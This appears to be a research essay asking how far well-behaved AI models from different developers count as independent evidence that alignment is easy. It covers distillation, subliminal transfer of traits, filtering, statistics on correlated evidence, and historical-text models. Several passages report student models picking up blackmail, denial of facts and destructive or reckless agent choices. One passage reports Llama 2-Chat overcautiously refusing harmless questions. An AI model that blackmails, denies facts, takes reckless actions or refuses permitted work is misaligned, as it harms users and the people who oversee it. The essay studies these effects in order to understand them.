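Real distillation uses answers in ordinary language rather than number sequences, which have almost no meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fondness for a country or a politician can pass between model families through ordinary answers, even after the researchers filtered out every reference they could find. Later work suggests that some meaning had survived the filter. Feng and colleagues found a word such as "grace" or "reverence" in about one in 200 of the answers meant to carry a fondness for Catholicism. A different AI judge, using the same instructions as the original one, rejected about half of these answers and only 2% of the others. When students were trained on data filtered by the new judge, they named Catholicism about half as often. This kind of transfer may therefore be closer to very faint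 imitation than to the effect in the theorem.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, studied traits that released models already had, so his results are more relevant to the dispute about copying. He trained student models on 20,000 answers from a teacher in another model family. For example, Qwen 3.5 often denies documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. A small Llama model trained on its answers denied about 35% of such facts, up from about 1%, even though a filter had found only four answers that touched on China. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political content may be responsible.

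He got mixed results for blackmail. Google's Gemma 4 threatened blackmail almost every time in a version of Anthropic's staged test. Training on Gemma's answers raised the rate in Nvidia's Nemotron model from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen base model stayed at 0–1%. In a third experiment, a Qwen student picked up some of the despair an older Gemma model expresses when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. Removing all mentions of Gemma and Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not reduce the despair it expressed.

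*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) comes closest to testing what a competitor would get from Claude's technical answers. Tang and Yen trained two versions of a large Qwen 3 model, one to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and one to avoid them. Both versions answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that both could solve. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained three smaller models with different base weights on each set of answers and tested them as agents choosing between a business goal and someone's safety.

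The small Qwen 2.5 student of the cautious teacher avoided harm in 59% of scenarios, compared with 31% for the student of the reckless one. The figures for IBM's Granite were 52% and 28%. Students picked up caution as well as recklessness, so a company that collects only technical answers might also get some of the teacher's concern for people. However, the students of the cautious teacher also became more hesitant when only property was at risk. Whether students complied with plainly harmful requests didn't consistently depend on their teacher, which fits the earlier evidence that refusals and other good conduct don't always go together.

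These results make it harder to dismiss the possibility that Kimi learned some good conduct from Claude's programming work, but they don't show that it did. Tang and Yen deliberately pushed their teachers in opposite directions. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker and Granite barely changed. The students also had only seven or eight billion parameters.

### What filtering can guarantee

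When a developer says it removed a teacher's traits from its training data, it usually means that it deleted the examples in which people or an AI judge could see those traits. This can stop a student from directly imitating those examples, but it guarantees little about what the student learns from the rest of the data.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gives an example with agents that had learned to prefer destructive actions. After filtering the teacher's 1,200 recorded tasks by keyword, the researchers added an AI auditor, which found only one more example to remove. Measured transfer averaged 35.5% before this extra check and 41.8% after it. The increase is probably noise, because results varied widely between training runs, but the check didn't help.

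Tang and Yen could locate part of the signal because they had both teachers. They looked for places in an answer where the two would have chosen different next tokens. These made up about 2% of tokens and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training shrank the gap between Granite students by 64% and between Qwen students by 28%, compared with leaving out random tokens. A company that distils Claude has no second Claude with a different character to compare it with. It could have another model rewrite the answers, but Tang and Yen found that this preserved the difference between students and sometimes added traits of the rewriting model.

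Replacing answers worked better than deleting them. When Conmy deleted the 4% of examples that involved role-play, Nemotron's blackmail rate stayed at 26%. When he kept those prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a model that seldom blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers also cut the Llama student's denials to about 5%. Both fixes require the developer to know which trait to look for.

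Newer methods look for the trait first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the suspicious data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also recovered the trait from some data that hadn't changed the student, so finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that the student acquired it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a change in the student's weights that recurs across different datasets from one teacher. This method assumes that teacher and student share a base, so it wouldn't settle the question for Kimi and Claude.

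Testing the finished student is more informative than inspecting its training data, but a narrow test can miss traits the student acquired. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 preferences within a category and measured how much each of the 30 increased in the student. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could make its student favour green. A developer that tests only for the trait it filtered out could therefore find nothing and miss a related trait.

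A developer that says it filtered Claude's values out of its training data could support that claim by training a second student on another teacher's answers to the same questions and showing that the two students behave alike on a broad set of tests. Without such a comparison, outsiders know what the developer says it deleted, but they still can't count its model as an independent attempt at alignment.

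## How much correlated results are worth

A model that learned partly from Claude may still be worth something as evidence, though it is not a fully independent attempt at alignment. Its developer could have failed, and may have solved part of the problem alone. How much the model should count depends on what independence means and how much the developer copied.

### Independence given the hypothesis

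In probability, two results are usually called independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Two developers' success in producing well-behaved models isn't independent in this sense even if nobody copied anything, because one success is a reason to think that alignment is easy, and therefore to expect the next.

The kind of independence that matters for evidence is conditional. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, argue that any discussion of independent climate models should start from it. Two results $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given a hypothesis $H$ if

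$$P(A, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H)$$

This is the same as $P(A \mid B, H) = P(A \mid H)$. For someone who already assumes $H$, learning $B$ doesn't help to predict $A$. If this holds for both $H$ and its rival, we can multiply the likelihood ratios of the two results.

To apply the test, imagine someone who knows for certain that alignment is hard to discover, and who then hears that Anthropic has succeeded. If Moonshot has access to Claude's outputs or Anthropic's methods, this news should make them think Moonshot is more likely to succeed too, so the two results are dependent. Without that access, the news should not raise their estimate of Moonshot's chances.

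Similarity between models doesn't show that one influenced another. Ten accurate thermometers in the same room show the same temperature without influencing each other. Annan and Hargreaves criticise a proposal to give less weight to climate models that resemble each other, since it would also penalise models that agree because they are all accurate. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, likewise say that models should agree wherever observations are good, and that independence matters for the parts that observations don't determine. If decent conduct is easy to produce, ten separate teams will make assistants that behave alike in most situations.

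Whether results are independent also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. All the developers train on human writing, which makes their results dependent as evidence that alignment is easy for any kind of AI. It doesn't make them dependent as evidence for the narrower claim that alignment is easy for anyone who trains on human writing, because that claim already assumes such training.

### The effective number of cases

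Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a set of correlated measurements is worth. Suppose that $n$ model families each get a score for good behaviour, and that each score is the typical result of an alignment attempt plus some deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. If the deviations are unrelated, the average score has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so it becomes more precise as $n$ grows. If every pair of deviations has the correlation $\rho$, the variance is

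$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

The effective number is the number of unrelated scores whose average would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten families with $\rho = 0.6$ count as about 1.6 independent ones, and with $\rho = 0.3$ as about 2.7. Adding more families hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Even a thousand families would count as fewer than 1.7 with $\rho = 0.6$ and fewer than 3.4 with $\rho = 0.3$.

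The formula assumes that all the scores vary equally, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the aim is to estimate an average. Real model families probably form clusters. Suppose nine of the ten are perfect copies of one another and the tenth is unrelated. The average correlation is then 0.8, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. But someone who knew which were copies could recover some of the evidence by counting the nine as one case and giving the tenth equal weight, for an effective number of two.

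The correlation $\rho$ is also hard to measure. It describes how far two families deviate together from the typical result, so researchers can't substitute the similarity scores they have measured between models' answers.

An effective number can also lead to overconfidence. Annan and Hargreaves discuss an estimate that CMIP3, an international collection of climate models, contained eight effectively independent models. The models' figures for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. If eight models were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all eight erring in the same direction would be $1/2^7$, or under 1%, so the true figure would almost certainly lie within the range. Annan and Hargreaves find this unrealistic because all climate models share some limitations. Comparing AI models would likewise not reveal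 a fault they all have.

### A worked example

Good behaviour is often closer to a yes-or-no result than to a score, and Bayes' rule applies directly to such results. To use invented numbers, suppose that a developer working alone gets a well-behaved model with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy to discover and 0.5 if it isn't. One success then multiplies the odds that alignment is easy to discover by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten independent successes multiply them by $1.8^{10}$, or about 357.

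Now suppose that the first developer succeeded alone, and that each of the other nine copied it with probability $c$ and otherwise worked alone. A copy succeeds with probability $f$, the fidelity of copying, whether or not alignment is easy to discover. If all ten models behave well, the ratio in favour of "easy" is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{cf + 0.9(1-c)}{cf + 0.5(1-c)}\right)^{9}$$

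With $c = 0.8$ and copies that always succeed, each later developer succeeds with probability 0.98 if alignment is easy and 0.90 if it isn't. Each later success favours "easy" by only 1.09 to 1, and all ten successes together favour it by about 3.9 to 1. The table shows the ratio for other values.

| Probability that a later developer copied | Copies always succeed | Copies succeed 90% of the time | Copies succeed 70% of the time |
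|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 357 | 357 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 84 | 94 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The amount of copying matters far more than how reliable it is. Less reliable copying makes the ten successes slightly stronger evidence, because a well-behaved model is then more likely to come from a developer that worked independently.

A ratio of 3.9 is worth about 2.3 independent successes, since $1.8^{2.3}$ is about 3.9. Someone who initially gave "easy" a probability of 10% should raise it to about 98% after ten independent successes, but only to about 30% after ten successes with this much copying.

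The example leaves out several things that could change the result. For instance, developers may copy more if alignment is hard, because working alone is then less likely to succeed. If half of them would copy when alignment is easy and 80% when it is hard, and copying has perfect fidelity, the ratio is only 2.9.

The figure of 0.5 is also generous to the pessimist. Under the optimistic argument, separate attempts would *mostly* have failed if alignment were hard. If a developer had only a 10% chance of success in that case, even the copied successes would favour "easy" by about 45 to 1. However, much of that ratio comes from treating the first success as the result of a single attempt. If ten developers had each tried independently with a 10% chance, at least one would have succeeded 65% of the time, and the others could then have copied it.

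Selection can weaken the evidence as much as copying does. Suppose nobody copies, but each developer can make three separate attempts and releases a model if any of them works. Each developer then has a 99.9% chance of releasing a well-behaved model if alignment is easy and an 87.5% chance if it isn't, so well-behaved models from ten developers favour "easy" by only about 3.8 to 1.

### What the same cases show about reproduction

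The ten successes are much better evidence that a known recipe is easy to reproduce. Suppose that copies succeed with probability 0.9 if reproduction is easy and 0.5 if it isn't, and that each of the nine later developers copied with probability 0.8. The first developer copied nobody, so its success is no evidence about how easy reproduction is. The other nine successes favour "easy to reproduce" by 52 to 1 if developers working alone succeed 90% of the time, and by 86 to 1 if they succeed half the time.

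More copying strengthens this evidence, because each copy is another test of whether the result can be reproduced. But the tests aren't fully independent. If all nine developers learned from Claude or GPT, their results show that those two companies' recipes are easy to copy, and some other recipe might be harder. Failed copies are also less visible than successful ones, so the true ratio is probably lower than 52 to 1.

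### Societies, species and climate models

Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. At a meeting in 1888, Edward Tylor compared marriage customs and rules of descent in several hundred societies and drew conclusions from which customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton, the chair, asked how many of the societies were independent, since some might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. Anthropologists often respond to the problem by choosing societies that are far apart in geography and language, which requires at least a rough idea of which ones are related.

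Biologists compare species in a similar way, for example to learn whether animals with larger bodies have larger brains. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, described 40 imaginary species in two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that evolved independently, but an ordinary statistical test found a significant link between them because the two groups happened to differ in both. He calculated that the 40 species were worth closer to 3 independent points than to 40. Picking species at random doesn't solve the problem, because they still come from the same two groups of near-identical species.

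Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences between species. If species 1 and 2 share a recent ancestor, the difference between them depends only on what happened after they split. The difference between species 3 and 4, another such pair, depends on other events, so the two differences are independent. The method then replaces each pair with an estimate of its ancestor and repeats the comparison further down the tree. This gives $n-1$ independent differences from $n$ species, and the researcher divides each one by its expected size.

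In AI, the method would compare two models that learned from the same teacher. If two developers trained on the same answers from Claude and only one added its own safety training, Claude's answers couldn't explain why their models behaved differently. According to Anthropic, the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 took different material from Claude, so those models aren't such a pair. Such comparisons could also show only whether a particular practice improves behaviour, not how easily the first developer found a working recipe.

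Felsenstein noted one case in which ancestry doesn't matter: when a trait adapts almost instantly to the current environment. He doubted this was common among species and thought researchers who relied on it should say so. The equivalent for AI would be post-training so thorough that nothing a model had learned from its teacher affected its conduct.

The closest parallel is climate modelling, where several organisations build software for the same purpose and share ideas, data and sometimes whole sections of code. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how temperature or rainfall varied in their simulations. The groups matched many of the known relationships. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component. A sequel, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and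 how we got there* (2013), reported that the next generation agreed better with observations and that the poorest models had disappeared, but that most of the new models were still closely tied to their predecessors.

Abramowitz and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from a family tree of climate models how to correct for shared ancestry. They describe a study in which Boé counted the components that models shared and found that even one identical component made their results measurably closer. But they argue that dependence varies with the question, because two models may treat the ocean the same way and clouds differently. Likewise, an AI assistant could count as a copy in a study of programming style and as an independent case in a study of refusals.

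### Cases that rule out a rival explanation

Scientists often trust a result more after obtaining it by several methods, a practice philosophers call robustness analysis. Many accounts require the methods to be independent, but in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Schupbach argues that good scientific practice often doesn't meet this requirement. In his view, a new method is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones did not, and a new case can be judged the same way.

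His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the pollen's unusual shape caused it. He then saw it in other pollens, which ruled out that explanation, and in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were nearly identical and far from independent, but each ruled out a competing explanation, until the best remaining one was that the liquid consisted of moving molecules.

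Schupbach also works out how much a hypothesis gains when a rival is ruled out. In the simplest case, the explanations exclude one another, and the gain depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives separate discovery a probability of 30%, copying 50% and everything else 20%. If a new case rules out copying, and separate discovery had predicted that case with near certainty, the probability of separate discovery rises to at least 60%. Discovery and copying can also both be partly true, and Schupbach covers this by treating explanations as competitors when accepting one removes the need for the other.

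On this account, another well-behaved model from a company that probably trained on Claude's outputs adds almost no evidence, because copying explains its behavior as well as easy discovery does. A well-behaved model would be much stronger evidence if its developer demonstrably had no access to other assistants' outputs, though human writing could still be the common cause.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that this reasoning fits experiments such as those on Brownian motion, but doubts that it fits most cases of agreement between simulations. If ten models of an epidemic all predict that a measure will work, the measure's success in the real world can explain their agreement only when combined with the assumption that the models are good guides to the world.

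This objection barely weakens conclusions about today's assistants, because they are the systems being studied. It becomes serious when someone uses them to predict how more capable future systems will behave. Ten well-behaved assistants support such a prediction only if present models are a good guide to later ones, and all ten could mislead in the same way. Harris compares the problem to reading a bathroom scale, where the number depends on both the person's weight and whether the scale works.

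### When the family tree is secret

These remedies require different amounts of knowledge about ancestry. Felsenstein's full method requires the whole tree, the length of every branch and a model of how traits change. Reviewers of his paper found its message "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simpler method, but he didn't have one that solved the problem. His best fallback requires only partial knowledge of the tree. It uses only pairs of species that clearly belong together, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, but it discards at least half the data and supports only crude tests.

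Even a complete record of AI models' ancestry wouldn't form a simple tree, because a developer can learn from several teachers at once. Climate modellers have also borrowed components from each other, and Abramowitz and colleagues note that the histories and source code of many climate models weren't freely available. Kuma and colleagues have since built a genealogy of 167 climate models from the models' code, according to the science news magazine Eos. A similar genealogy of AI assistants would have to trace training data, which most developers keep secret.

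Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by their outputs, a method that needs no records of how the models were developed. They could compare their groups with known relationships between the models, but outsiders can't check most suspected links between AI assistants.

People who suspect copying can't treat the developers as independent, even if they don't know who copied whom, because the suspicion is enough to make one developer's success a reason to expect another's. In the worked example, the ratio fell from 357 to 3.9 even though the copiers weren't identified. Annan and Hargreaves write that "ignorance implies independence", because someone who can't use one result to predict another has no reason to treat them as linked, but this applies only to people with no idea of a link.

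Uncertainty about the amount of copying also weakens the evidence more than averaging the ratios would suggest. Suppose that a later developer's probability of copying is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and that copies always succeed. The correct ratio is then only 5.9, far below the 44 obtained by averaging the table's ratios for these rates (84 and 3.9). Ten successes would be very surprising if alignment were hard and few developers copied, so someone who assumes that alignment is hard should conclude that copying was common. A serious possibility of widespread copying therefore removes most of the evidence for easy discovery, even if copying was rare.

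Schupbach's approach is the least affected by secrecy, because it requires reliable records for only one well-chosen case and doesn't require knowing the rest of the tree. With a copying probability of 0.8 and perfect fidelity, one more success of unknown origin multiplies the odds by 1.09, while one from a developer that verifiably worked alone multiplies them by 1.8. About seven successes of unknown origin would raise the odds as much as the verified one.

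## Models and experiments with less shared data

Assistants that companies built before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are the best candidates for well-behaved models whose developers had no other assistant to copy. A few later models come close because people wrote their training answers or because their developers used only old text.

### The first assistants

OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3, whose web text dates from 2019 or earlier. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3. But it was much more successful at being helpful than at being harmless. OpenAI wrote in its paper on the model that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could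 harm someone.

Anthropic trained its model to be both helpful and harmless. Its crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers in ordinary conversations, and in other conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers. Training on their choices made the model more helpful and harder to provoke into harmful answers, but the two goals conflicted, and the more harmless versions often avoided sensitive questions. DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, had 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. People who tried to trick it into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for DeepMind's earlier dialogue model.

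Each company had its own base model and raters, and each attempt could have failed, so the attempts are three separate tests of whether a team can make a decent assistant with reinforcement learning from human preferences. But because all three companies used that method, and some of the researchers had worked at more than one of them, the attempts are closer to one discovery of a working method than to three.

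Google's LaMDA, which the company described in detail in January 2022, is a better candidate for a second discovery. Google used crowdworkers' labels to train the model to rate its own draft replies for safety and quality. The system then discarded the unsafe drafts and sent the highest-rated one that remained. This method used no reinforcement learning, but its developers belonged to the same research community and read the same papers.

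With the invented success rates used earlier (0.9 if alignment is easy to discover and 0.5 if it isn't), three independent successes favour "easy" by 5.8 to 1, while one success favours it by 1.8 to 1. Someone who initially gave "easy" a 10% probability should raise that to about 39% after three independent successes, or to about 17% after one.

Counting only these models would also leave out attempts that went worse. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, after training it largely on conversations between people. Within days, users had got it to repeat antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 election, even though Meta had safety measures and an experienced team. So before ChatGPT, capable companies that tried to build a decent chatbot only sometimes succeeded. These systems all only held conversations, so they aren't evidence about agents.

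### Assistants trained on people's answers

After ChatGPT's release, some developers still paid or persuaded people to write and judge answers. The best-known examples are OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from April 2023; Dolly 2.0, from the software company Databricks, the same month; and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, from July 2023.

| Assistant | Pretraining text ends | Example answers | Preference data |
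|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | September 2022 | About 27,500 that Meta selected from paid writers' work, plus some by the model itself | Over a million comparisons by people, including public data from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAssistant (LLaMA version) | 2022 | Conversations by over 13,000 volunteers | The volunteers' own ratings |
| Dolly 2.0 | 2020 | About 15,000 by Databricks employees | None |

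Llama 2-Chat is the strongest case of the three. Its pretraining text ends two months before ChatGPT appeared, and Meta used no competitor's model to write or grade its training answers. For part of the safety training, Meta told Llama to answer safely and responsibly, then trained it on its own answers with that instruction removed. On a standard test of toxic text, about 25% of the largest version's outputs were toxic before post-training and almost none were afterward. On about 2,000 hostile prompts, Meta's raters judged Llama 2-Chat's answers unsafe no more often than ChatGPT's, though Meta wrote both the prompts and the grading rules.

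Llama 2-Chat was also overcautious in a way that ChatGPT wasn't. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2-Chat refused more than a third of them outright, and GPT-4 fewer than one in ten. Models aligned independently should differ in incidental habits like this one, whereas a model trained on ChatGPT's answers would probably have refused about as often as ChatGPT did.

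Even so, Meta already knew the method from the InstructGPT paper, and some of its preference data came from Anthropic. Llama 2-Chat shows that a well-funded team can reproduce the method without a teacher model, but it provides little evidence about whether Meta would have found the method alone.

The evidence from the other two projects is weaker. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote their answers in the months after ChatGPT's release, when anyone could paste in or imitate its replies. The organisers recommended the models only for academic research. Databricks told the employees who wrote Dolly's training answers not to use generative AI, so those answers probably contain less text from other models. Dolly could answer everyday questions in a recognisable assistant's manner, but Databricks gave it no safety training to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and warned that it might reflect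 objectionable material in its pretraining text.

So human answers can replace a teacher model's, but of these three developers only Meta has strong safety results, and it paid for a very large number of human judgements to get them. Using a teacher is far cheaper, as Wang and colleagues showed with their thousand examples from DeepSeek-R1.

### Assistant-like answers from base models

If base models can already behave like assistants, the post-training data may matter less than it seems to, whoever wrote it. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tried to make base models answer like finished assistants without fine-tuning, by putting sample answers in the prompt along with rough hints about what the new answer should contain. The base models' answers were then as similar to the assistants' answers as those were to one another. Lake and colleagues conclude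 that current post-training selects the useful part of what a base model can already write and doesn't extend what the model can write.

They also looked at why assistants give less varied answers than base models do. Most of the apparent loss of variety came from dropping irrelevant or unhelpful answers and from combining the content of several short answers into one long one. If that is right, some of the similarity between different companies' assistants comes from all of them giving fuller answers, which they could do without copying one another.

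The result supports the optimistic argument less than it first appears. The hints supplied part of the content, and the sample answers showed the base model which role to play. Good answers under those conditions show that the base model can write them, but it could probably also write cruel or dishonest answers if it were given examples of those. Lake and colleagues measured how similar the answers were, not whether a model behaves well when it has a reason not to.

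The date when developers collected a base model's training text also matters. By 2025 many base models had been trained on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers and could imitate a chatbot for that reason alone. Models whose training text ends in 2022 or earlier were trained on far fewer. Anthropic's 2021 experiment with fourteen sample conversations is less affected by this problem, because there was hardly any chatbot text to learn from, but it produced a much cruder assistant. Researchers could find out how much AI text contributes by repeating Lake and colleagues' test, with the same prompts, on base models from before and after November 2022.

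### Models that have read only old books

A more drastic way to avoid AI text is to train only on writing from before computers existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. One reason they give for this is that modern models are all closely related, because their makers trained them on the web either directly or through other models' outputs. This bears directly on the argument from many developers, since what researchers take for a fact about language models in general could be a fact about the web.

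Talkie's pretraining data contains almost no AI text, but it does contain some later history. The model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations from documents with wrong dates or modern introductions.

Talkie's post-training, however, did involve modern AI. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to synthetic prompts and trained talkie toward the answers Claude preferred, which raised Claude's average rating of its instruction-following from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gives the model some modern habits. After reinforcement learning, an earlier, smaller version was "speaking in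 listicles". If talkie turned out to be honest and considerate, it could be because of Claude's influence.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep modern text out of the answers. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They took every post-training answer from an old document and rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". For some of the longer conversations, they used catechisms, scenes from Dickens and debates in the British Parliament.

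Modern models still helped produce the pairs of instructions and answers. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then trained their own 1913 model on those pairs to write instructions for a much larger set of answers, and an AI judge selected about 288,000 of the resulting pairs. A judge that chooses among passages from 1913 has much less influence than one that grades a model's own replies, but it can still favour passages that sound like a modern assistant.

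TypewriterLM lost little ordinary usefulness under the strict method. GPT-1900, another historical model, learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. GPT-4o mini compared the two on 376 prompts that a model of the period could reasonably answer, and chose the better version of TypewriterLM 46.5% of the time. The two didn't differ significantly on a separate test of following precise instructions. At this low level of ability, a model can learn to follow instructions about as well from old books as from a modern teacher's answers.

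Neither model's aligned behaviour has been measured well, because the main tests of both cover knowledge, language and instruction-following. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive text, and Luo and colleagues give a similar warning and plan to add safeguards to later releases. The historical models have the cleanest data of any recent assistants, but we can't yet tell from them whether an assistant needs AI text in its training data to behave well.

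Such a test would have to distinguish bad character from outdated norms and from weak ability. A model that has absorbed the norms of 1913 might keep its promises and answer politely while recommending mercury as medicine and repeating the racial theories of the time. It would lose points on a modern safety benchmark for both the medical advice and the racial theories, although only some of this would reflect bad character. Honesty is easier to test across periods, because writers in 1913 also thought it wrong to claim to have read a document that doesn't exist. But a weak model may make false claims by mistake. When Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events from before its cutoff, it correctly described and dated only 6.2% of them.

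### What the differences between models show

Copying and shared human writing can both explain why models are similar, so clear differences between models are evidence of how much a developer's own choices matter. The largest difference in *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* is between Anthropic and xAI. The correlation between how aligned a trait is and how strongly a model's answers favored having more of it was between 0.62 and 0.72 for Anthropic's four models and about 0.04 for Grok 4.1. The reported margins of error are too narrow because they treat five repeats of each question as separate data. Counting each question once leaves 346 data points and gives a range of roughly −0.07 to 0.14 for Grok 4.1, which is still far below the correlation for any Claude model.

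The correlation also varies considerably between releases. It rose from 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.72 for Opus 4.5, but fell from 0.69 for GPT-5 to 0.58 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.27 for Grok 4 to 0.04 for Grok 4.1. All these models were trained on human writing, so human writing alone doesn't determine a model's self-descriptions.

All 22 models, including Grok, opposed becoming more dishonest, harmful or power-seeking. They also opposed about twenty other traits, including "stupid", "anxious" and "inarticulate". The agreement looks like a core of good values that any training on human text would produce, though part of it may just be a response to unflattering words.

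The scoring makes Grok's result harder to interpret. The author counted "obedient", "docile" and "submissive" as aligned and "independent" as misaligned, but a model could have good reasons to reject submissiveness. Grok 4.1 also contradicted itself. When asked how much it would want to become more scheming, it answered 1 on one occasion because this would undermine trust, and 5 on another because it would be more fun. Its low correlation therefore reflects unstable answers as well as different ones.

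Self-reports of this kind are good evidence about how developers trained their models to describe themselves, because every model got the same questions and a gap as large as the one between Claude and Grok has to be explained by training. They are poor evidence about how the models behave, since a model can learn the approved answer to a question about honesty without learning to be honest. As a better check, the author suggests fine-tuning models toward a trait they say they oppose and measuring whether they are harder to change than models that don't object. Behavioural tests also show differences, such as GLM's and Kimi K3's very different rates of deception, so the models differ in more than what they say.

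### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A laboratory could test the main explanations against each other with two pretraining runs on web pages from before November 2022. It would add a large collection of conversations with AI assistants to one run and an equal amount of conversation between people to the other. This would be a better test than comparing talkie with a modern model, because the web of 2026 differs from the writing available in 1930 in many ways besides containing AI text.

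The laboratory would then train three assistants from each base model. All six would learn from the same everyday answers written by people, so that they could hold a conversation. In each group of three, one assistant would get no safety data, one would get safety answers written by people, and one would get an existing assistant's answers to the same safety prompts. The table shows the behavior that each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

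| Main source of good conduct | No AI text: no safety data | No AI text: human safety data | No AI text: teacher's safety data | AI text: no safety data | AI text: human safety data | AI text: teacher's safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing in general | good | good | good | good | good | good |
| AI text on the web | poor | poor | good | good | good | good |
| Direct copying of a teacher | poor | poor | good | poor | poor | good |
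| The developer's own safety work | poor | good | good | poor | good | good |

The assistant with human safety data and no AI text is the most informative. If it behaves well, good behavior requires neither a teacher nor chatbot text from the web. The assistant with neither AI text nor safety data shows whether human writing is enough by itself or whether the developer has to do more. Real results would be less clear-cut than the table. For instance, Tice and colleagues found that ordinary human writing about AI made their models behave worse, so even the pure "human writing" row may be too optimistic.

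Experiments should also vary the amount of safety data. If the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues is right, a model trained on AI text should need fewer examples to become a polite assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the polite assistant character starts with a probability of 1% in a model trained on AI text and 0.01% in a model trained without it, and that each example doubles the odds in its favour. The first model would need 7 examples to make the character more likely than not, and the second would need 14, so a hundredfold difference in starting probability would add only seven examples. AI text could therefore have a large effect on a base model and still make little difference to a finished assistant.

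For the results to be credible, people would have to grade the answers, because an AI judge might favour assistants that resemble it. People would also have to write the human safety data under supervision, to keep chatbots' answers out of it. The laboratory should repeat each post-training run several times, and test honesty and agentic work as well as refusals. It should also check whether the assistants trained on a teacher's answers refuse the same odd harmless questions as the teacher, to test whether copying leaves the expected traces.

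This experiment would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. It needs two pretraining runs, and Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. But models of that size can't do agentic work, where the answer matters most.

A cheaper first step is already possible because Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computing, on a public collection of web pages. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Researchers could give both models the same post-training on etiquette manuals and human judgements, without using Claude, and compare their honesty. Any difference could come from a century of other changes in writing, but if talkie did just as well, AI text would seem unnecessary for honesty.

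Even the result most favorable to the optimists would not fully settle whether developers could discover alignment methods independently, because the researchers would already know that human preference data and written safety examples work.

### The 2026 limits on distillation

American companies may have started a cruder version of this experiment by making their models harder to distil. If Chinese assistants behave well because of a steady supply of answers from Claude and GPT, models trained after that supply shrinks should behave worse. The natural test is to compare Kimi K3 with its successor, and Zhipu's recent GLM models with GLM-5.5.

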